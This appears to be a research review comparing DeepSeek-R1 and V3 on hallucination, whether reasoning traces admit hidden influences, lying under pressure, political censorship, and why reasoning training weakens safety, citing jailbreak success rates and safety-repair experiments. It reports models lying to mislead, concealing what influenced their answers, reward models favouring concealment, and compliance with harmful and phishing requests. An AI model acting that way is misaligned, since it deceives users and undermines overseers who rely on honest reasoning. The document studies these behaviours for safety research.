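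When R1 writes that a request is dangerous and then helps, it was at least partly able to recognise the danger. The trace does not show why it helped, and R1 may also recognise danger without mentioning it in the trace. V3 produces no trace, so its text cannot show whether it recognises danger more or less often than R1. Researchers could train similar probes on both models, but these studies examined smaller ones.

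## Tests of hallucination and of whether the models admit what influenced them

R1 answered harmful questions more often than V3 in several tests. Researchers have also compared the two models on made-up facts, lying, political questions, and whether their written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. R1 did worse than V3 on some of these and better on others.

### Additions to a summary

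A hallucination is an unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In some tests the support must come from a document the model was given, while in others it can come from any source.

The best-known comparison of R1's and V3's hallucination rates is Vectara's blog post *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, which Semafor covered in February 2025. Vectara had both models summarise the same articles, then scored the summaries with HHEM, a model it built to detect statements that the article does not support. HHEM flagged hallucinations in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's.

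Vectara also tried a method from Google that uses general-purpose language models as judges. Depending on the judges, the hallucination rate was 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3. R1's rate was still higher, but about one and a half times V3's instead of nearly four times.

Vectara sells a service that answers questions from a customer's documents, and advertises hallucination detection as part of the service. It also argues in its posts that HHEM is better than the judges that showed a smaller gap. Its check with human readers therefore matters more than the headline figures.

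*Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes that check. Vectara picked 50 articles where HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's, and five people reviewed the summaries.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination | 19 | 46 |
| Benign | 7 | 33 |
| Not benign | 12 | 13 |

A benign hallucination adds something that the article does not support but that a reader would accept from general knowledge. For example, R1 described the 2011 film *Rio* as animated, which is true but was not in the article. Benign hallucinations account for 26 of the 27 extra hallucinations in R1's summaries. They could still matter to someone who needs a summary to contain only what a document states.

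Vectara chose articles on which HHEM's verdicts differed, so these counts don't estimate how often each model hallucinates. HHEM's overall rates imply that R1 wrote the flagged summary in at least 78% of such cases, so selecting them weighted the sample against R1.

The choice of sample also makes HHEM look more accurate. It agreed with the human readers on 88% of R1's summaries, but flagging every summary would have produced 92% agreement. A language model simply asked to look for hallucinations agreed on only 14%, compared with 8% for flagging nothing. Such models evidently missed most of R1's additions, which probably explains why they found a smaller gap.

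Vectara then tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. It put R1's reasoning traces into V3's prompt and told V3 to use them in its summary. V3's hallucination rate, measured by HHEM, fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Asking V3 to think step by step, without R1's traces, lowered it to 1.5%. Vectara concludes that reasoning is not the main cause and suggests that R1 tends to "overhelp" by adding facts it was not asked for.

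The experiment suggests that the content of R1's traces is not enough to cause the additions. R1's training could still have made it more likely to add facts when it writes the summary itself. Three other reasoning models also had higher hallucination rates on HHEM than their conventional counterparts, but the gap ranged from half a point for a Gemini model to 13 points for QwQ. If reasoning training contributes, the size of its effect varies a great deal between models.

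### False claims in long answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) gave V3 and R1 six sets of open questions that call for long factual answers. Adding a true fact does not count as an error in these answers, as it would in a summary. An automatic tool, VeriScore, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Google search results. The table gives precision, the percentage of claims that the results supported.

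| Question set | Contents | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | questions about particular objects and concepts | 75.0 | 65.3 |
| FAVA | requests for information from several sources | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaFact | factual requests from real users | 66.9 | 55.5 |
| Biography | short lives of people on Wikipedia | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Factory-Hard | difficult questions checked by people | 22.3 | 14.8 |
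| FactBench-Hard | difficult questions from chatbot users | 62.9 | 50.1 |
| Average | | 55.0 | 44.7 |

R1 had lower precision than V3 on all six sets and also made fewer supported claims per answer, an average of 27.0 compared with 30.7. Dividing these numbers by each model's average precision gives roughly 60 claims per answer for R1, of which 33 were unsupported, and 56 for V3, of which 25 were unsupported. VeriScore counts true facts from any source as supported, so benign additions cannot explain this gap.

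Chen and colleagues did not have people check VeriScore's verdicts because, they say, it would have cost too much. VeriScore's mistakes could have produced the same result on six different sets only if they fell mainly on R1, which is possible but unlikely.

GPT-4o compared the two models' answers for overall quality and chose R1's 55% of the time, even though they contained more unsupported claims. This may be connected with R1's helpfulness reward, which DeepSeek based on V3's preferences between answers. If V3 failed to detect false details, the reward could have favoured impressive answers with errors in them, but nobody has tested this. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that reinforcement learning for reasoning models concentrates on maths and code and neglects factual accuracy.

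One experiment showed that reasoning and reinforcement learning need not lead to more false claims. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before answering, first with example answers and then with GRPO, rewarding supported claims and answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. The model's precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. When the researchers rewarded precision alone, the model learned to include correct facts that were less relevant to the question. The choice of reward seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

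### Short factual questions

R1 answered short factual questions in English more accurately than V3. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, DeepSeek reported scores of 30.1% for R1 and 24.9% for V3. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, ran the test independently and got 28.5% and 23.8%. On TriviaQA, an easier quiz with almost 18,000 questions, R1 scored 79.0% and V3 76.8%. The gaps on both tests are about five standard errors. But on Chinese SimpleQA, R1 scored about 4 points below V3, which DeepSeek attributed to safety training.

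R1 can recall more facts than V3 and still make more false claims. The scores count only correct answers and treat a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so a model that guesses more often could score higher while stating more falsehoods. R1 can also use a whole reasoning trace to recall one fact, but a long answer contains dozens of claims, and R1 may check only a few of them.

Yao and colleagues argue that the training recipe determines whether reasoning models become better or worse at recalling facts. In their tests, models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning improved, as R1 did relative to V3. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, and one with 7 billion parameters fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. They link such losses to models repeating themselves or giving answers that do not match their reasoning.

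R1-Zero does not fit this rule, because reinforcement learning alone raised its SimpleQA score about 10 points above V3-Base's. Yao and colleagues tested this recipe only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their result may apply only to smaller or less stable training runs. V3-Base was too expensive for them to run, so they compared R1 with V3 instead, and their figures cannot separate the effects of R1's training from those of V3's.

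Training other models to imitate R1's text did not reliably give them R1's better recall. The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model scored 16.9% on SimpleQA, compared with 21.9% for the Llama model DeepSeek made it from.

### Mentioning a hint

A reasoning trace is more useful for oversight if it mentions what influenced the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions:

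1. The model answers a question from MMLU, the general-knowledge test.
2. The researchers ask the question again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to that option, a second model reads its reasoning and judges whether it admits that the hint changed the answer. Repeating the hint is not enough.

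Both models were told to think step by step, so V3 wrote out its reasoning too. When the professor's opinion changed a model's answer, R1 admitted the influence 59% of the time and V3 7%. For the other hints, the last column of the table gives the highest rate among the seven conventional models tested, including V3, so V3's rate was no higher than that.

| Hint | R1 admits it | V3 admits it |
|---|---|---|
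| A professor's opinion | 59% | 7% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | at most 2% |
| A black square beside one option, after examples where it marked the correct one | 25% | at most 3% |
| An answer falsely presented as the model's own earlier reply | 6% | 0% |
| The user objects and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% |

R1 acknowledged the first three hints much more often than V3 did, but it still did not acknowledge the professor's influence in 41% of cases or the black square's in 75%. Someone who relied on R1's traces to detect hidden influences would miss many of them.

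Reasoning models wrote two to five times as much reasoning as conventional ones, so R1 may have mentioned more hints only because it mentioned more of everything. Chua and Evans checked for this by also counting cases where the judge credited a model with admitting an influence that had not changed its answer. The reasoning models still did better than the conventional ones. They also did better than random mentions would have, except on the last two hints in the table.

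Some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. The models changed 1% to 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, while the hints typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. When the hint did not cause a switch, the model had no influence to admit, so the real rates of admission may be somewhat higher than measured.

Chua and Evans suspect that training with reward models discourages these admissions. They had GPT-4o act as a reward model and score pairs of responses, one admitting the hint and one concealing it. Both responses in a pair reached the same answer, so checking the answers against a key would have scored them equally. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o scored the concealing response higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which reasoning model had written the pair.

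This explanation fits how the two models were trained. DeepSeek trained V3 with a reward model, while most of R1's reinforcement learning did not score the content of its reasoning trace, so R1 had no direct incentive to hide an influence there. But GPT-4o is only a stand-in for V3's reward model, and which responses that reward model scored highly is unknown.

Supervised examples can also teach a model to admit influences. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model, which had no reinforcement learning of its own, admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama model almost never did. R1 may also have learned much of its openness from its fine-tuning samples.

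Two of the hints resemble tests of flattery, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with someone. These rates cover only cases where a model had already given way to a hint, and measure how often it admitted the influence. They don't measure how often each model gives way, as a test of flattery would.

### Lying under pressure

A model that gets a fact wrong may not know it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief and the situation implies an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues treat a model as holding a belief if it answers a neutral question consistently three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions. They then give the model a reason to state something else, for example while it drafts a press statement.

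Across 1,500 cases, V3 lied in 53.5% and R1 in 42.9%. The gap of 10.6 points is almost six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The automatic judge's final labels matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases. The 13.6% disagreement rate is larger than the gap between the models, but random errors would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create one.

A model that lies less is not necessarily honest more often, because it also avoids lying when it dodges the question or has no consistent belief. R1 did not lie in 57.1% of cases, but none of the models whose results Ren and colleagues show was openly honest in more than 46%. R1 must therefore have been evasive or had no consistent belief in at least 11% of cases.

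Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were no more honest. V3 and R1 had the same pretraining, so their different rates of lying come from post-training or from the way R1 reasons before it answers. The difference may appear only when the pressure to lie is indirect. When Zhou and colleagues openly told the models to deceive someone in a phishing test, V3 and R1 both attempted it every time.

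### Political questions

R1 evades questions about Chinese politics much more often than V3. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions on sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that at least one of three other companies' models flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. V3 censored 13.4% of these.

In nearly all censored responses, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement praising China or its government's position. Outright refusals made up only 2.7%. V3 showed the same pattern, but its few refusals mostly concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

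R1's rate on this collection is 100% because Naseh and colleagues included only questions that R1 censored. This makes the comparison unfair to R1, since any question that V3 censored and R1 answered would have been left out. They also wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 subjects, without selecting them by R1's response. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of those on another 20, so its overall rate was at least 88%.

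They did not report V3's rate on the new set, but it can be estimated. If V3 again censored 13.4% of the questions that R1 censored, and also censored every question that R1 answered, its overall rate would be only about 24%. The way the first collection was made is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

R1 probably learned most of this behaviour in its last training stage, which included the safety reward. The six distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on the same 800,000 samples without that stage, censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. A model can easily learn such behaviour by imitation if the examples are common enough. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning samples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them, the model censored 95.5% of separate questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples therefore probably contained few censored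 answers, although a small number could have had little effect among so many.

Compared with V3, R1 censored far more questions about Chinese politics, but in *Thoughtology*'s test it also gave harmful answers to far more requests about weapons and drugs. R1's training therefore did not weaken its tendency to refuse or evade in general, and any explanation of its safety record has to account for both results.

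## Experiments on what caused the safety gap

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, so R1 never had V3's refusals to lose. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore can't show that reinforcement learning on maths and code reduced V3's caution, which is a common explanation for R1's weaker safety results. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers turn a chat model into a reasoning model, and wrongly gives the step from V3 to R1 as an example.

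Other models provide better evidence, because researchers can measure a safety-trained model, train it on reasoning and then measure it again.

### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems weakens caution | A safety-trained model gives more harmful answers after this training |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples weakens refusals by itself | A safety-trained model gives more harmful answers after fine-tuning on worked solutions, without any reinforcement learning |
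| A long reasoning trace gives an attack more room to work | The same weights give more harmful answers with reasoning turned on than with it off |
| R1 had too little safety training, or had it too late | Reasoning models with plenty of safety training resist attacks, and extra safety examples repair the ones that don't |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Too little safety training is the hardest to test on DeepSeek's own models, because DeepSeek documents little safety training for R1 and none for V3, so outsiders can't tell which model had more.

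### Fine-tuning on reasoning examples

DeepSeek trained its distilled models without reinforcement learning, so they can show what fine-tuning does by itself. But only one of the six started from a safety-trained chat model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 70-billion-parameter model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the other five started from base models. Comparing those five with the matching chat models would repeat the mistake of treating V3 as R1's starting point.

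The 70-billion-parameter model did 4 to 27 points worse than Llama 3.3 on five of the six prompt sets that Zhou and colleagues used, and 7.5 points better on the sixth, the WildGuard jailbreaks. So fine-tuning can make a safety-trained model less cautious without any reinforcement learning. It is less clear that the reasoning examples caused this, because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples also included general requests, and the fine-tuned model may have picked up R1's tendency to comply.

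Huang and colleagues tested reasoning models that other groups had made from a safety-trained chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and had an automatic moderation model judge the answers. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Of the versions fine-tuned on worked solutions, LIMO gave harmful answers to 29.5% and s1.1-32B to 60.4%. With 1,000 questions, neither increase is plausibly due to chance.

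They also list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, at 50.7%, as a descendant of the same chat model. It came from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so the 50.7% can't be read as a rise from 16.7%. Their suggestion that models become more harmful as they get better at reasoning is also weaker, because only two models are left to support it.

Many of the harmful answers may have been mild. For example, Huang and colleagues treat a request for "the f word" in Spanish as harmful, and s1.1-32B went through a list of Spanish swear words in its reasoning to find it. The scores are still useful for comparing models on the same questions, but a score of 60.4% doesn't mean the model gave dangerous help that often.

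These results don't transfer directly to R1. DeepSeek applied R1's fine-tuning to V3-Base, which probably refused very little to begin with, so there was little refusal behaviour to weaken. But the results do suggest that training on worked solutions makes a model more likely to answer whatever it is asked. Any refusals in R1's fine-tuning data made up only a small part of the text, and the rest may have made R1 less likely to refuse.

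### Before and after reinforcement learning

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. A classifier built for HarmBench judged the models' answers to 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves safety.

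However, the average for reinforcement learning covers six training runs, three of which started from plain base models. The table separates those three from the others, using percentages calculated from the rates Cho and colleagues give for each collection.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (plain base) | reinforcement learning, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
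| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (plain base) | reinforcement learning, maths, with GRPO | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (plain base) | reinforcement learning, maths, with another algorithm | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | reinforcement learning, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | reinforcement learning, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
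| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | supervised fine-tuning (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before the training. Harmful answers increased in all three runs that began from a safety-trained chat model. The increases in the two smaller models could be due to chance. The 4-point increase in the 32-billion-parameter model is about 3.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it came from BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The rate barely changed on the other four collections.

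Despite its title, the study gives some evidence that reinforcement learning on maths can make a safety-trained model less safe. The effect was small compared with that of supervised fine-tuning, which raised the same model's rate by 15 points in one case and 34 in the other.

Cho and colleagues also did much less training than DeepSeek. They used a standard set of maths problems and stopped early, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. A longer run might do more damage to safety. They tested every model with a plain template ending in "Let's think step by step" instead of its usual chat format, which may have made the chat models less cautious even before the extra training.

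Cho and colleagues back up their results with a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has several ways of answering a question. Each way *r* has a chance *g*(*r*) of earning the reward and a chance *s*(*r*) of being safe. If training reaches its ideal end point, it multiplies the probability of each way by *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/*β*), where *β* is the size of the penalty for drifting, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The average safety of the answers then changes by

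covariance of *s* and *w* / mean of *w*

with both calculated for the model before training. If safe ways of answering are no more or less likely than unsafe ones to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

This argument treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for maths problems and harmful requests, so training on one can change how it handles the other. The formula leaves out this side effect, which is what people worry about. Maths training never rewards an answer to a harmful request, so *w* is the same for every way of answering one, and the formula gives no change.

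Cho and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much safety can change when it is related to reward. The limit is √(*χ*²), where *χ*² measures how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values. If a model goes from solving a problem a quarter of the time to always solving it, the limit is √(4 − 1), or about 1.73. This limit is too loose to be informative, because safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1.

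Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found even less damage from reinforcement learning. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one task each and measured how much their scores fell on other tasks, including two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The table shows the results of training the two larger models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

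| Model and training | Change on Countdown | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +29.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | +10.4 | −29.2 |

Only two of the five other tasks concerned safety, so a drop in safety might not show in the average. For Llama, if both safety scores had fallen by 10 points, the other three scores would have had to rise by 7.5 points each to produce the same average, which is possible but not very likely. The puzzle training, at two passes through the data, was also far milder than R1's.

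Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made little difference in most cases, so the penalty does not explain why reinforcement learning did so little harm to the model's other abilities. The protection seems to come from training the model on its own current answers, which keeps each change close to what it already does. Supervised fine-tuning also did much less damage when the model wrote new training examples at the start of each pass. If this holds for larger models, DeepSeek's replacement of the reference model every 400 steps would have been less of a threat to existing behaviour than it seems.

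Researchers can also look for the cause by testing a model after each stage of its training, but they can't do this for R1 because DeepSeek hasn't released the intermediate versions. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released theirs (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of these versions, all with 7 billion parameters. The chat branch (Instruct) and the reasoning branch (Think) both started from the same base model and went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the models' final answers to harmful requests from two public collections.

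| Share of answers judged unsafe | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Base model after reinforcement learning on maths alone | 35.1% | 39.2% |

The reasoning branch was already less safe than the chat branch after supervised fine-tuning, by 5.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 on AILuminate. By the end of training, the gaps narrowed to 3.7 and about 5.6 points. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't explain why the reasoning branch was less safe. Training on pairs of answers raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Latif and colleagues point out that the branches had different data and goals, so the comparison can't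 isolate reasoning as the cause.

The last row of the table is the closest available substitute for a safety test of R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on maths alone made the Olmo base model slightly safer on one collection of prompts and slightly less safe on the other. The change on AILuminate, which has 1,200 prompts, was about two standard errors, so it may not be real. On SORRY-Bench, other versions trained by reinforcement learning alone ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general tasks, so the result evidently depended heavily on what the developers rewarded. A low rate in such a model does not always reflect refusals, because a muddled answer can also be useless to an attacker.

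Reasoning models are not always less safe than chat models. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded less often on Nvidia's Llama-based reasoning model than on Llama 3.3 (53.5% versus 58.6%), and about equally often on the two Qwen models.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Comparing the two modes tests whether reasoning at the time of answering makes a model less safe. It doesn't test the effect of reasoning training, because both modes use the same weights.

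Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The increase in the largest model could be due to chance (*p* = 0.0535). The increases were larger, at 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, when unsafe text in the reasoning trace was also counted.

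They also reworded the harmful requests in 20 styles. The most effective style succeeded 97.9 to 99.1% of the time with reasoning on and 92.6 to 95.3% with it off, so turning reasoning off gave little protection against that style.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* (September 2025) covers larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which has both modes. The table gives success rates for the report's 120 plain harmful requests and 96 jailbreak prompts.

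| Model | Plain, reasoning off | Plain, reasoning on | Jailbreak, reasoning off | Jailbreak, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. This would normally produce fractions, but the researchers probably counted each answer as a success or a failure, because the four DeepSeek jailbreak rates in the report correspond exactly to 64, 38, 33 and 24 successes out of 96.

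V3.1's jailbreak rate was 9 points lower with reasoning on than off, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. On plain requests, the two modes differed by two answers. These results are therefore no evidence that reasoning at answer time makes a DeepSeek model less safe, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Reasoning had a much clearer effect on two of the other models. With it, Qwen3 complied with more than twice as many plain harmful requests. Gemini also complied with more of them, but its jailbreak rate fell by more than half. Ying and colleagues found a similar reversal between V3 and R1. Perhaps a reasoning trace helps a model detect a deceptive prompt but also helps it find a way to fulfil an open request, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. Developers may also use different safety examples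 to train the modes with and without reasoning, so the comparison may reflect training as well as reasoning.

Models that produce long reasoning traces can still strongly resist jailbreaks. None of the 96 jailbreaks worked on OpenAI's o3, or on its open model GPT-OSS-120B at any of the three levels of reasoning effort tested. A trace may give attacks more opportunities to succeed on some models, but this can't be a general rule.

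In the same test, V3.1 without reasoning had a jailbreak rate of 34.4%, about half that of V3-0324 (66.7%) and slightly below that of R1-0528 (39.6%). Reasoning can't explain the difference between V3.1 and V3-0324, because neither model was using it. DeepSeek may have improved its safety training.

How the researchers ran the models may also have affected the results. They used both DeepSeek's own service and other hosts, because V3.1 replaced the older models on DeepSeek's service during the study. If they ran V3.1 on DeepSeek's service and the older models elsewhere, DeepSeek's risk control system could have blocked some of V3.1's answers, though far fewer than it blocked in DeepSeek's own tests.

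### Repairing a reasoning model with safety data

If a reasoning model is unsafe because it had too little safety training, more safety training should help. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable answers. They tried two kinds of example. One kind came from SafeChain, a safety dataset with long reasoning traces. The other, which they call DirectRefusal, used the same short trace every time, followed by a refusal. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips.

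| | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the original chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain examples | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal examples | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model became worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. The model may have learned from the short traces to stop thinking early, even about maths. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability a "safety tax". They measured only harmful answers and reasoning, so their results don't show whether the model also started refusing harmless requests.

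The SafeChain examples halved the share of harmful answers and lowered reasoning scores by less. The average score on the three reasoning tests fell by 7 points, but nearly half of that drop came from three fewer correct answers on AIME, which has only 30 problems. The 4-point drop on MATH-500 is a better guide. The SafeChain paper had reported that training on its data could improve some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues found no such gain, though they used only a sample of the collection's harmful requests.

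The same SafeChain examples did not make LIMO safer. Its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, and its GPQA score fell by 8 points. DirectRefusal reduced the rate to 1.2% but lowered the GPQA score by 15 points. So whether a small amount of data restores a model's safety depends heavily on the data and the model.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability that comes with safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and another method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. Latif and colleagues describe STAR-1, which uses 1,000 carefully chosen examples of reasoning about safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts with fine-tuning on safety reasoning, then applies reinforcement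 learning to prompts of moderate difficulty, with checkable safety rewards.

Latif and colleagues report one of the smallest losses of reasoning ability from a safety repair. They worked on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model it came from. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers and moves the weights towards the better copies. A further term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Using 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, the method cut the unsafe rate to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of 200 maths problems than before.

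That result needs confirmation because it comes from a single training run, and the researchers had checked earlier trials on the same test prompts. The same Claude model scored both the training answers and the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that Claude scores highly. The small number of prompts is also a little misleading, since the method generated 90,000 answers to them.

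A quick repair doesn't show whether a model had kept an earlier ability to refuse or had never learned to refuse much, because refusing may simply be easy to learn. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model that Huang and colleagues misclassified came from a plain base model, so it had no earlier chat training to recover. DirectRefusal still reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%, almost as large a fall as in s1.1-32B, which did come from a safety-trained model.

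The revised R1, R1-0528, could recognise sensitive requests. The *FlagEval Findings Report* analysed its reasoning traces automatically and found that every trace on plain harmful requests showed awareness that the subject might be controversial, yet 31.9% of the answers contained enough detail to help with something harmful. This supports the view that the model needed more training in acting on what it recognised.

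DeepSeek's safety training for the original R1 used GRPO with a safety reward instead of example refusals. Latif and colleagues also tried GRPO with a safety reward on VibeThinker-3B, using 1,000 prompts, 800 of them harmful. The unsafe rate fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%, and the maths score fell by 5 points. R1's brief safety training could have been similarly ineffective. But a 3-billion-parameter model is a poor stand-in for R1, and R1's last training stage did change how it handled Chinese political questions.
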